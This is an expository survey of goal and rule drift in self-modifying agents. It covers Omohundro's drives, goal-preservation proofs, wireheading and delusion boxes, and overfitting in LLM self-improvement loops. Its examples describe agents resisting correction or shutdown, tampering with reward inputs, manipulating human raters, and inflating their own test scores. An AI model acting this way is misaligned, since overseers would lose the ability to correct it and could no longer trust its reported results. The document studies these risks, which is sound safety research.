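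More recent work has moved redesign back inside the system. *Self-Designing Software* (2025), published in *Communications of the ACM*, explores how a system can become "an active member of its own design team". Such software reasons about its own design and builds better variants of its building blocks as it meets new conditions. This removes one limit of the factory, which can only use existing parts. But a library's annotations don't cover a part the software has just made, so the software would also need a reliable way to describe its new parts.

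### Where drift could enter

The group did not study whether an agent's goals would survive a series of rebuilds. *Structuring Agents for Adaptation* and the 2004 comparison are both about whether agents can keep up with a changing environment, and neither reports any measurements of goal drift. But they describe the rebuilding process in enough detail to work out where drift could enter. The rest of this section does that, using hypothetical examples of things going wrong.

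Drift would be any change to the analyser's rules or purpose that came with the rebuild and that nobody had approved. Its new use of synonyms is not drift, because its owner requested and approved that change.

This can happen through the requirements, because the Dutch factory can modify them as well as the design. Brazier and colleagues explained in 1998 that such a change may come from a discussion with the client or from a default assumption. The owner of the analyser avoided one such assumption by stating that synonyms count as better quality. If she had asked only for "better analysis", the factory would have had to interpret the phrase itself. It might have taken it to mean reading more pages, and then judged the finished design by that interpretation instead of hers.

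The factory may also drop a requirement. Van Splunter and colleagues note that the process may remove conflicting needs, but they don't specify which need should go or whether the owner has to agree. Suppose the owner also wants every answer within ten seconds, and looking up synonyms takes longer than that. The factory can resolve the conflict by dropping either the time limit or the synonyms. Either way, the final design satisfies every remaining requirement, so a report that it meets its requirements would not reveal the loss.

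The factory sometimes has to drop a need, because no design can satisfy two contradictory demands. The design model's history of earlier requirements would show which need was dropped, but that protects the owner only if she looks at the history or the factory has to show it to her before the new agent starts work.

Preferences are easier to lose in a rebuild than hard requirements. Suppose the owner would like Dutch pages to come first when two pages are equally relevant. If no available ranking component can do this, the factory may reasonably set the preference aside. Van Splunter and colleagues describe redesign as working from "new, additional" requirements, which suggests that the old ones still apply, but their example lists only the five new ones and never shows the old ones being carried over. If the next rebuild started from the blueprint and a fresh list of needs, the factory would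 not take the preference into account, even if a suitable component had since become available.

Losing some requirements would amount to value drift. The web-page analyser has no utility function, so its purpose exists only in its requirements and in the components that satisfy them. The information gatherer in the 1998 trace would have lost part of its purpose if the prototype had not restored the requirement about scientific publications.

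### When a component does not match its annotation

Even if every requirement survives, the agent may not satisfy them all. Brazier and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as knowing how to repair a car, from an ability, such as actually repairing one. A component's annotation can list an ability that the component lacks.

In the analyser, for example, the conceptual description calls for a ranking by search term, but the operational counting component counts matching pieces of text. Unless something else in the agent separates words, a search for "train" will also count "training" and "constraint", and a page about staff courses could outrank a page about railways. Adding synonyms can make this worse, because short synonyms can also match parts of unrelated words. The co-ordination pattern would not reveal the error, because the analyser would still collect, plan and complete its jobs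 in the right order.

Better annotations would help, but the factory's annotations were one of its weak points. According to the AISB paper, the Dutch factory used only minimal vocabularies to annotate its components and followed no shared standard. The paper also notes that web services can change or disappear while other programs are using them. If the analyser's synonym database were such a service, its operator could add looser synonyms, and the analyser's judgements would change without a rebuild or any change to the blueprint.

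### A rule that nobody wrote down

An agent can also lose a rule that was never listed as a requirement. Suppose the programmer of the original analyser wrote a limit of 50 pages per site into the code of `web-page-analysis` to avoid overloading small websites. If the page selection component supplied 4,000 addresses, the main component would pass on only the first 50. The owner knows about the limit and approves of it, but she has never listed it because the agent has always obeyed it.

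She now sends the factory her five requirements. The factory replaces `web-page-analysis` with `extended-web-page-analysis`, moves the page selection component into the new version and adds the synonym component. The limit was in the code around the slots, which the factory has discarded. The new analyser offers two levels of quality, uses synonyms and follows its co-ordination pattern, so it passes every check, but the next time it examines a large site, it reads all 4,000 pages.

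This is rule drift, because the analyser has the same purpose but has lost a restriction on how it may pursue it. The owner might not notice, or might even be pleased, since reading more pages could make the results more thorough. The people who run the websites are the most likely to notice. The next rebuild would start from the new blueprint, which lacks the limit, so nothing would prompt the factory to restore it. Other rules could disappear in later rebuilds in the same way.

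The programmer could be blamed for leaving the page limit out of the old component's description, since Van Splunter and colleagues want the description of a reusable part to include its assumptions and behaviour. But even a full description would not be enough to save the limit, because the factory chooses new components by comparing them with the stated needs, and no stated need mentions a limit. To prevent the loss, the factory would also have to compare the old agent with the new one and ask the owner about every difference that her request did not explain.

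The owner could instead make the limit a hard requirement. The factory could then reject components that break it, but only if the annotations in its library include how many pages each component will read. Without that information, the requirement would remain after the rebuild, but the factory couldn't check which designs meet it.

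## Would a rational agent protect its own goals?

Goal preservation is the claim that a rational agent has reason to protect its present goals if it decides on its own rewrites, because changing a goal affects whether the agent achieves it. "Rational" here means only that the agent chooses the action it expects to serve its goal best. The goal can be anything, including one its designers would regret. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent factory, which has no goals that depend on the agents it rebuilds and so keeps only what someone has told it to keep.

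### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. By a drive he meant behaviour that helps with a wide range of goals, such as acquiring resources. He made the argument in prose. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. The agent can predict how its actions, including changes to itself, will affect the world.
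2. It ranks outcomes with a utility function.
3. When it considers a change to itself, it ranks the results with the utility function it has now.
4. After the change, its successor will act on whatever utility function the successor has.
5. A successor with a different utility function will usually achieve less of what the present one rewards.

It follows that a change of goals usually ranks below leaving the goals alone, so the agent doesn't make the change.

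*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's Self-Aware Systems website, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot would resist a change to its utility function that made it also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. Suppose it plays 100 games a day and the change would make half of them checkers. Under its present function, that is a loss of 50 games of chess. All 100 games would count fully under the new function, but the robot decides using its present one.

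The second premise needs some defence, because a system may start with several goals and no rule for combining them. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) considers a robot that should play both chess and checkers, and must decide how much each is worth when it can play only one. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals, which they can do by encoding their preferences in a utility function. Until a system has done this, it has no definite function to protect, so its priorities could shift considerably while it settles the weights. Goal preservation would then keep whatever weights it had settled on.

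### Hibbard's proof

Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions* turns the argument into mathematics. Two equations give the value of a policy π that responds to the history h with an action a′ and a next policy π′:

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′), where π(h) = ⟨a′, π′⟩

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

The upper equation adds the utility of the history so far to the discounted value of what comes next. The lower one averages over the observations o that could follow an action, weighting each by ρ, the probability the agent assigns to it. The same utility function u appears at every step, whichever policy is acting, so the equations build in Omohundro's third premise. Hibbard's agent, π*, always chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

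Hibbard proves that π* always chooses itself as its next policy if three conditions hold. The discount γ must stay constant. The environment must not be able to read or alter the agent's program. And the agent must change its policy only for a strict gain, so it keeps its current policy in a tie. Hibbard defends the last condition by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no improvement.

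The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* switched to a different policy. The strict-gain condition requires the switch to be worth more than taking any action and keeping π*. So after at least one possible observation, the new policy must do better than π* would. But after that observation π* would choose the best available pair of action and next policy, so no other policy can do better, which is a contradiction.

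Hibbard argues that the agent can still improve its predictions under this proposition. It can't judge a better model of the world by looking ahead with its old one, so it has to learn the better model from its history, and the framework already includes that kind of learning.

The strict-gain condition matters because without it, the agent could switch to any policy whose value tied with its own. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which leaves open what other optimal policies might do. For safety, they want to know that things can't go wrong, so showing that they can go right isn't enough.

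### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues also examine agents that violate Omohundro's premises. They define three kinds of agent by varying which utility function the agent uses to score the future and which policy it expects to choose its later actions. In the definitions below, Q is the value of taking an action now, E is an average over what the agent might observe next, and V is the value of everything after that.

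- A hedonistic agent maximises Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]. It scores each result with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent maximises Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)]. It scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions even after a rewrite.
- A realistic agent maximises Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]. It scores the future with its current utility function and predicts its later actions from the policy it is about to install.

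Hibbard's equations describe a realistic agent. A hedonistic agent violates Omohundro's third premise because it judges a change by the goals the change would produce. An ignorant agent overlooks the fourth premise because it doesn't expect its successor to act differently.

For the hedonistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that the best possible policy is to install a utility function that gives every history the maximum score of 1. The agent then expects a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 if γ is 0.95. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how its successor will act. The theorem doesn't determine whether the successor will resist being shut down. It may be indifferent, or in the worst case it may care only about surviving to keep collecting its score, which could make it hard to stop.

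The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that take the same action in the world but install different successors. It is therefore indifferent between a harmless change to itself and a disastrous one, and could damage its own circuitry by accident. Everitt and colleagues expect this fault in agents whose designers assumed that actions affect only the outside world. Even an agent with a good model of its own workings could have the fault, if its value function did not use the model's predictions.

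If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function u₁, then every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by u₁. To see why, suppose the agent's current policy is optimal and the agent considers a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent gives every percept some probability above zero, so even a rare failure lowers the successor's expected score. The agent would score higher by installing a successor without that flaw, so it doesn't choose the flawed one. The successor it does choose is optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next rewrite.

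This improves on Hibbard's result because it covers all optimal policies and lets the agent break ties in any way. The agent can still change itself, for instance to compute the same decisions faster. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, which would be hard to do without forbidding useful changes. A successor may be badly prepared for situations that the agent's own choices never lead to, but those flaws should never affect what it does.

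However, the theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the agent knows what each modification would do to it and that it optimises perfectly. The guarantee does not cover agents that optimise imperfectly. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the first assumption an important next step. They also measure performance by u₁ itself, and call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent does well by that measure. If u₁ is a bad description of what people want, the agent will still pursue it.

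### The paperclip calculation

A small example shows how the three agents reach different decisions. An agent has a utility function that gives one point per paperclip. Today it can either keep this goal and make 10 paperclips tomorrow, or rewrite the goal so that every outcome scores 1,000. If it rewrites the goal, its successor will have no reason to make paperclips and will make none.

| Agent | Score for keeping the goal | Score for rewriting it | Decision | Paperclips made |
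|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal | 10 |

The hedonistic agent scores tomorrow with tomorrow's function, which gives 1,000 points for an empty factory. The ignorant agent scores tomorrow with today's function, but expects to make 10 paperclips either way, because it overlooks what the rewrite will do to its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses today's function, and it correctly predicts that its successor will make nothing. Raising the 1,000 to a million would give the hedonistic agent a stronger incentive and make no difference to the other two. (In the model itself, utilities lie between 0 and 1, but dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the comparisons unchanged.)

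Under Hibbard's strict-gain condition, the ignorant agent would keep its goal in a tie, and Everitt and colleagues note that his statement is also true of ignorant agents. But this protection is fragile. Suppose the command that rewrites the goal also releases one finished paperclip stuck in the machine. The ignorant agent compares 11 paperclips with 10, rewrites its goal and ends up with only one paperclip. The realistic agent compares 1 with 10 and refuses.

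A realistic agent can also protect a goal that its designers meant to be temporary. Suppose they have it make paperclips at first and plan for it to learn a better goal from its users. Each lesson that moves the agent away from paperclips is a loss by its current goal, so a realistic agent would prefer to become an agent that doesn't learn. It would resist correction by people for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues see a similar problem with exploration. Designers sometimes make an agent try random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Each random action lowers the agent's expected utility, so it may rewrite itself to stop exploring.

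### Tampering with the evidence

The realistic agent will not change its utility function, but it may still change the function's input. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess player whose utility is the reward it receives with each percept. The agent would not replace this utility function with a constant, because it would then play worse chess and score lower by its current function. But it would score highly by that same function if it altered the chess program to always report a win, because it would then receive the reward without having to win.

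The same thing could happen in the paperclip factory. If the utility function counts the paperclips a camera reports, the agent could put a photograph of 1,000 paperclips in front of the lens. Its present function would give 1,000 points for the photograph and 10 for making real paperclips. Goal preservation makes the problem worse, because the agent then has reason to protect the function the photograph satisfies.

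Ring and Orseau made this idea precise with a "delusion box", which *Model-based Utility Functions* describes. Besides its ordinary action, the agent chooses a function that transforms each observation before the agent receives it. A reward-seeking agent can set this function to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box existing, and suppose honest behaviour earns an average reward of 0.6. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), so the box is the better choice once P exceeds about 0.71. The agent can become almost certain that the box exists by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them formally.

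His remedy is to define utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations. In one of his two examples, the agent earns a point whenever its last action matches the current value of a variable in the environment that it can observe directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. An agent with accurate observations can predict the value on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If the agent fakes its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the delusion box alone.

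Hibbard acknowledges that two small examples don't show that the remedy works in general. The remedy gives the agent no reason to keep watching a world that it can already predict perfectly. Before the agent has learned its model, designers must also specify what the utility function should look for in it, and that specification may match nothing in the model or match the wrong thing.

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) separates self-delusion from a second problem, in which an agent that gets its reward from humans manipulates or threatens them to increase it. An accurate view of the world doesn't prevent this, because the humans really do give the higher reward. Hibbard proposes comparing the value that humans assign to the same course of events before and after the agent's action. If they would have rated it 0.4 before and rate it 0.9 after, the 0.5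 increase comes from a change in the humans, and the action receives a value of 0. The agent learns from such past cases to avoid similar actions. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this learning will always generalise correctly, and suggests that designers may have to settle for statistical confidence.

### When changing a goal serves the goal

Omohundro qualified his fifth premise with "usually" and discussed exceptions. Self-Aware Systems describes a system so poor that it accepts payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would rather accept changes that keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and a criminal system may agree to "rehabilitation".

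These decisions follow the same calculation as the refusals. If a buyer offers the paperclip agent 40 paperclips to start valuing cakes instead, the realistic agent accepts because it would get only 10 by refusing. If its owner will otherwise shut it down, it accepts a new goal that still leads to 6 paperclips, since a shutdown would lead to none. These exceptions show that a rational agent can change its goals, but they support the premise that it judges changes by the goals it has now.

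Threats give an agent a further reason to change its goal, even if nobody asks it to. Suppose an extortionist will destroy 8 of the agent's 10 paperclips unless it hands over 5. An agent that cares only about paperclips hands over the 5, because keeping 5 is better than keeping 2. But it could first rewrite its goal so that refusing threats matters more than any number of paperclips. If the extortionist can see this change, they may give up, because the threat can no longer succeed. If p is the probability that the extortionist carries out the threat anyway, the rewritten agent expects to keep 10 − 8p paperclips. That is more than 5 when p is below 0.625, so in that case an agent that cares only about paperclips has reason to replace that goal.

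Such cases don't contradict the results of Hibbard or of Everitt and colleagues, whose assumptions exclude them. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's percepts don't depend on how it has modified itself, but they do if someone pays the agent to change its goal or if the change makes an extortionist back down. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, so a buyer could never check that the agent had changed its goal as agreed. Self-Aware Systems calls such situations rare and artificial, but they would become less rare if agents often dealt with others that could inspect their code.

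One possible reply is that the agent could change its behaviour without changing its goal. It could promise to advertise the marketer's products, or adopt a policy of refusing threats. That works if the other party will accept a promise or can verify the policy. Changing the goal is worth more when the other party expects the agent to look for a way to break its commitment, because an agent with the new goal would not want to.

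The change may also be hard to undo, because the successor would judge a return to the old goal by its new one, and would usually have reason to refuse. A series of bargains could therefore leave an agent with a goal very different from its original one, even if it approved each change according to the goal it had at the time. A realistic agent that foresaw the whole series would reject the first bargain if the later ones would set back its original goal too much. An agent that failed to foresee the later offers might accept it.

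### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They dispute part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a superintelligent AI would pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its ultimate goals were. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The thesis concerns only means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to an agent with any ultimate goal, however pointless.

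According to Southan and colleagues, abandoning a goal does not in itself mean that an agent has failed to take a necessary step towards any goal it has. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button, so on the second day she no longer has the goal and stops. On their view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

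The obvious answer, which Southan and colleagues call the delay objection, is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button. They accept that means-rationality normally forbids an agent from ensuring that it will later lack the means to its goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs.

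A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that an agent is irrational because it fails to take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it has yet failed to reach the goal. This reply fits the widely accepted principle, stated in Ferrero's *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* (2012), that if a person intends to do one thing and believes that another is a necessary means to it, she ought to intend the other too. Ferrero finds it much less clear whether rationality also constrains how attitudes held at different times relate to each other.

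On the first day, Marian intends to paint the wall and believes that she must press the button to do it. The ordinary principle that agents should take the means they believe necessary to their ends therefore already applies to her, and the case against her needs no further constraint across time. Failing later doesn't excuse her, since someone who neglects to buy paint on Monday also fails only when the paint runs out. Southan and colleagues need another reason to treat the goal as a special kind of means, and the critic seems right that they haven't given a convincing one.

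Southan's replies in the same discussion show that the two sides disagree about whether an agent can fail by a goal it has abandoned. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a friend's cake on Tuesday. A commenter named Petr thinks she failed by the goal she had on Monday, but Southan thinks she didn't fail, because the goal was no longer hers on Tuesday. Similarly, a rewrite would mean 10 fewer paperclips by the paperclip agent's present utility function. On Southan's view, the missing paperclips don't count against the agent, because after the rewrite it has no goal that requires them.

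Petr and another commenter concluded that Southan's argument works only for extremely short-sighted agents. If two actions each produce 10 paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes, an agent that counts only the next step finds them equally good. An agent that counts its lifetime output of paperclips prefers to keep its goal, and planning two steps ahead is normally enough to produce that preference. Southan rejects this reading and also denies that the argument concerns Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents. He claims only that an agent which drops its goal breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he isn't predicting what any agent will do.

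This claim is narrow enough to leave the mathematical results intact. A realistic agent by definition maximises its present utility function over the whole future, so it keeps its goal whether or not philosophers would call changing it irrational. The objection counts more against the broader idea that every rational agent must be like this. Seth Herd, another commenter, doubts that an agent really has a goal if it doesn't care whether that goal comes about. Southan defines a goal more broadly, as an end that the agent intends to bring about, and argues that nobody should assume a superintelligence will care about its ends as people do.

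An agent might also keep its goals for reasons other than means-rationality. If it believes murder is wrong, it has a moral reason not to become an agent that murders. If it has well-being, giving up a goal could make its life go worse. Southan and colleagues set these reasons aside because the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold without them.

Southan accepts that it is plausible that real AI systems will have preferences that protect themselves in this way, and he hasn't worked out how to build one that doesn't. The commenter who raised the question knew of no satisfactory formal description of an agent indifferent to changes in its goals. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is indifferent, but only because it mispredicts its own behaviour.

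## How do small errors add up over many rewrites?

An agent can accidentally lose a rule even when it has every reason to keep it. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a rule that no test checks, such as the look-up program's rule to ask before using a password. The rule's chance of surviving 100 rewrites is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance drops below one half at the 69th rewrite. Over 100 rewrites, an agent with twenty such rules would lose about 13 of them on average.

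This calculation treats the rewrites as independent, meaning that the chance of losing the rule is always 1%, whatever happened in earlier rewrites. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Probability that the rule is in place after 100 rewrites |
|---|---|
| Every rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the rule | 0.37 |
| Half of all updaters lose it 2% of the time, and the rest never do | 0.57 |
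| The chance is 1% for the first 50 rewrites and 3% for the next 50 | 0.13 |
| A test catches nine out of ten losses | 0.90 |
| Each later rewrite has a 10% chance of restoring a lost rule | 0.91 |

With two kinds of updater, the average risk in the first rewrite is still 1%, but the rule is more likely to survive many rewrites because the bad updaters cause all the losses. In an extreme case, one updater in a hundred always deletes the rule and the others never do, so the probability of survival is 0.99 after one rewrite and still 0.99 after a hundred. The risk could rise over time if an agent's instructions keep getting longer and its updater cuts more and more text to make room.

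### Agents that optimise imperfectly

An agent can also install a worse successor because it misjudges it. Everitt and colleagues ruled this out only for perfect optimisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend the same mathematical model to four kinds of imperfect agent:

- An imperfect optimiser makes choices whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best available.
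- A misaligned agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is slightly wrong.
- An ignorant agent optimises perfectly, but the probabilities it gives to future observations are slightly wrong.
- An impatient agent optimises perfectly, but discounts the future too steeply.

The loss at a given step is the difference between the most utility the agent could get from then on and the utility it will get. The figures below come from the worst-case formulas, with the correct discount factor γ set to 0.95. At that value, no agent can get a total utility of more than 20.

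| Imperfection | Size of the error | Largest loss at step 1 | Largest loss at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 16 |
| Utility function | 0.01 per step | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Beliefs | 0.01 per prediction | Between 6 and 7 | Between 6 and 7 |
| Discounting | 0.90 instead of 0.95 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Only imperfect optimisation allows the loss to grow exponentially. The bound on the loss at step t is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which here doubles about every 14 steps until it reaches the maximum of 20. Losses from other causes can be large, but they don't grow, because a perfect optimiser keeps choosing successors that suit its current goals and beliefs.

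The errors can grow this much because discounting gives distant losses little weight. Tětek and colleagues construct an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a chain of policies in which each installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 104 policies choose the good action and all later ones choose the bad action. From step 105 onwards, the agent loses all the value it could have had, which is 20. Discounted to step 1, that loss is only 20 × 0.95¹⁰⁴, or about 0.096, which is within the tolerance of 0.1.

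By step 50, the same future loss counts for about 1.2. The fiftieth policy therefore falls well short of the standard the first one met, although nothing has yet gone wrong in the world. Tětek and colleagues also prove that if the agent still meets the original standard at some later step, its loss at that step is at most ε, so the loss can grow exponentially only if successors no longer meet that standard.

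The contrast with agents that can't modify themselves is fairly weak, because a fixed policy can take the whole history into account and so could also act well for 104 steps and badly afterwards. Tětek and colleagues exclude this by assuming the fixed agent is accurate to within ε in every situation, while they require this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. This difference is reasonable if the fixed agent runs the same optimisation procedure at every step, since self-modification could replace that procedure with a worse one.

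An agent might also accept the risk of a large loss if that loss is unlikely enough. In a variant of another of their examples, the agent installs a successor that fails completely after one particular observation, which has a probability of 0.005. The agent would lose 19 if this happened, but the expected loss is only 0.095, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.1 might accept the successor.

This deterioration matters little to someone who really values the future less than the present, because the total discounted loss never exceeds ε. It matters if designers care about the distant future and use discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change to itself and that no human ever corrects it. They don't expect every imperfect agent to deteriorate as quickly as their bound allows.

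### Selecting on noisy scores

An agent that can't calculate the value of a rewrite has to test it, and test scores are partly luck. Suppose ten variants of a program are equally good, and each one's score is its true ability plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring variant looks about 3 points better than it is. With four variants, the overestimate is about 2 points, and with sixteen it is about 3.5.

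A short test is much noisier than this. If the look-up program answers 70% of questions correctly, its score on twenty questions has a standard deviation of about 10 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 525 questions.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a general formula for this effect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors that differ between variants, s the standard deviation of their true quality, and κ the expected maximum for the number of variants (1.54 for ten). On average, the winner's apparent advantage is too large by κσ²/√(s² + σ²). If the variants are equally good, s is 0 and the formula gives the 3 points above. If s is 2 points, the same as σ, the overstatement falls to about 2.2 points, and the winner is truly about 2.2 points better than the average variant.

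Choosing a lucky variant does no harm if all the variants are as good as the current program. But if each is really 1 point worse, and the measured differences have independent errors of 2 points, the best of ten will still appear to be an improvement about 97% of the time. If the program tests each round on new questions and keeps the best variant whenever it scores higher than the current program, it will record an average gain of about 2 points per round while its true performance falls by about 1.

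Hu and Tang measured these effects in Qwen language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of test items, and Hu and Tang measured its true accuracy on 600 other items. The tasks were classifying questions (TREC), classifying bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

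The first rewrite often helped, because the original instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. In a study by Hu and Tang, with a design fixed in advance, the final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. With 16 items, a newer model that started from an already good instruction appeared to gain 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but its true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77.

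These loops mostly stalled rather than getting steadily worse. In the main Banking77 runs with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points, while true accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The loops may have stalled because they reused the same test items. Once a version whose score was inflated by luck is in place, later versions have to beat that score, which blocks some harmful changes and perhaps some good ones. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their results are consistent with it but don't prove that it was the cause.

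Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help over whole runs. One such rule selected a version using half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half, but this worked no better than keeping the highest scorer. Hu and Tang learned more about what had happened by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average exaggeration, although individual estimates were still typically wrong by about 6 points.

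False improvements also put rules that no test checks at risk. If only 30 of 100 accepted rewrites improve the program, each of the other 70 exposes the password rule to the same 1% risk for no benefit. If the agent accepted only the 30 useful rewrites, the rule's probability of surviving would be 0.74 instead of 0.37.

### When a proxy stops tracking the real aim

A larger test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. The look-up program gets a point when its owner marks an answer right, which is a proxy for the answer being right. Early edits may improve both the score and the accuracy, for example by fixing a script that misreads timetables. Later, an edit could raise the score further by making wrong answers harder for the owner to check.

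Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, offers a mathematical model of this process. A generator produces attempts, a verifier scores them, and an updater adjusts the agent's parameters in the direction that the scores favour. The true gradient is the direction that would improve real performance fastest. Chojecki writes the actual update as:

update = a × (true gradient) + generation noise + verification noise + bias

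The number a, between −1 and 1, measures how well the verifier's score follows real performance. Chojecki derives a condition under which the next update should improve real performance on average:

a > (ηL/2)(a² + N₁ + N₂)

η is the step size, L limits how sharply performance can curve, and N₁ and N₂ are the variances of the two kinds of noise, each divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If ηL is 0.1 and N₁ and N₂ are both 2, then a has to be above about 0.2.

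In the model, *a* falls as the agent optimises, in proportion to how far the agent's parameters move. If *a* starts at 0.9 and each update reduces it by 0.01, it reaches the threshold of 0.2 after 70 updates. Doubling the step size raises the threshold to about 0.4 and doubles the reduction per update to 0.02, so *a* reaches the threshold after 25 updates. New human feedback or a better verifier could raise *a* again.

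Chojecki explicitly presents this decay as a heuristic, and the paper includes neither a derivation nor experiments that estimate how fast *a* falls. The decay also can't be universal. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so an agent trained on the results can't find a gap between a recorded win and a real one.

The condition for improvement has a firmer basis, but it also relies on approximations. It comes from a second-order expansion of performance around the current parameters, and Chojecki assumes that the noise terms are uncorrelated and the bias is negligible. The assumption about bias is a problem here, because a proxy that consistently rewards the wrong thing creates that kind of bias. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so an agent below the threshold may still improve, but it has no guarantee of expected improvement.

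Chojecki proves that averaging the scores of M judges divides the variance of the verification noise by M if their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share, which limits what an agent can gain by asking several copies of the same model to approve its work.

### When a self-modifying learner can still generalise

A rewrite can also make the agent so flexible that its success on past examples is no longer evidence that it will succeed on new ones. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this happens in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They first titled the paper *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and published it under its present title in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

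They measure flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules in a family can label in every possible way. One learner they describe labels points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree up to 19 can match any twenty labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on twenty examples is no evidence that the learner has found a pattern. The learner may keep raising the degree because each increase improves its fit to the examples it has.

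Wang and colleagues call a family of rules learnable if a learner can almost always find a rule close to the best in the family after a number of examples that doesn't depend on where the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version that contains a single memorised table of answers has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can switch to any possible table can fit any data.

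On a real computer, the VC dimension is always finite because memory is finite. A rule file of one megabyte has at most 2^(8,000,000) possible versions, which limits the VC dimension to 8 million. But a learner might then need millions of examples, so in practice how large the VC dimension can be matters more than whether it is finite.

To keep the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule. The agent accepts a rewrite only if it passes both gates:

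1. The rewrite reduces the measured error on a separate validation set by at least 2e + τ.
2. The new version's rules lie within a family, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, whose VC dimension is at most K.

With high probability, the gap between measured and true error is at most e for every rule in the family. The margin τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If e is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error has to fall by 2e + τ, or 5 points. If the old version has a measured error of 30%, its true error is at least 28%. A new version with a measured error of 25% has a true error of at most 27%, so it is at least 1 point better.

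Because the limit applies to every rule in the family at once, the agent can reuse the validation set without accepting a rule because of a lucky score. The two-gate rule also limits the number of rewrites. If the true error starts at 30% and the best rule in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can accept at most 20 rewrites that each lower the error by one percentage point. An untested rule with a 1% risk of being lost in each rewrite would survive all 20 with a probability of at least about 0.82.

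Keeping the limit e small takes a great deal of data. The limit is roughly √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. If K is 10, δ is 0.05 and the formula's constant factor is taken as 1, reducing e to 2 points takes about 32,500 examples. With the look-up program's twenty questions, e would be about 81 points, and no rewrite could pass because the measured error would have to fall by more than 160 points.

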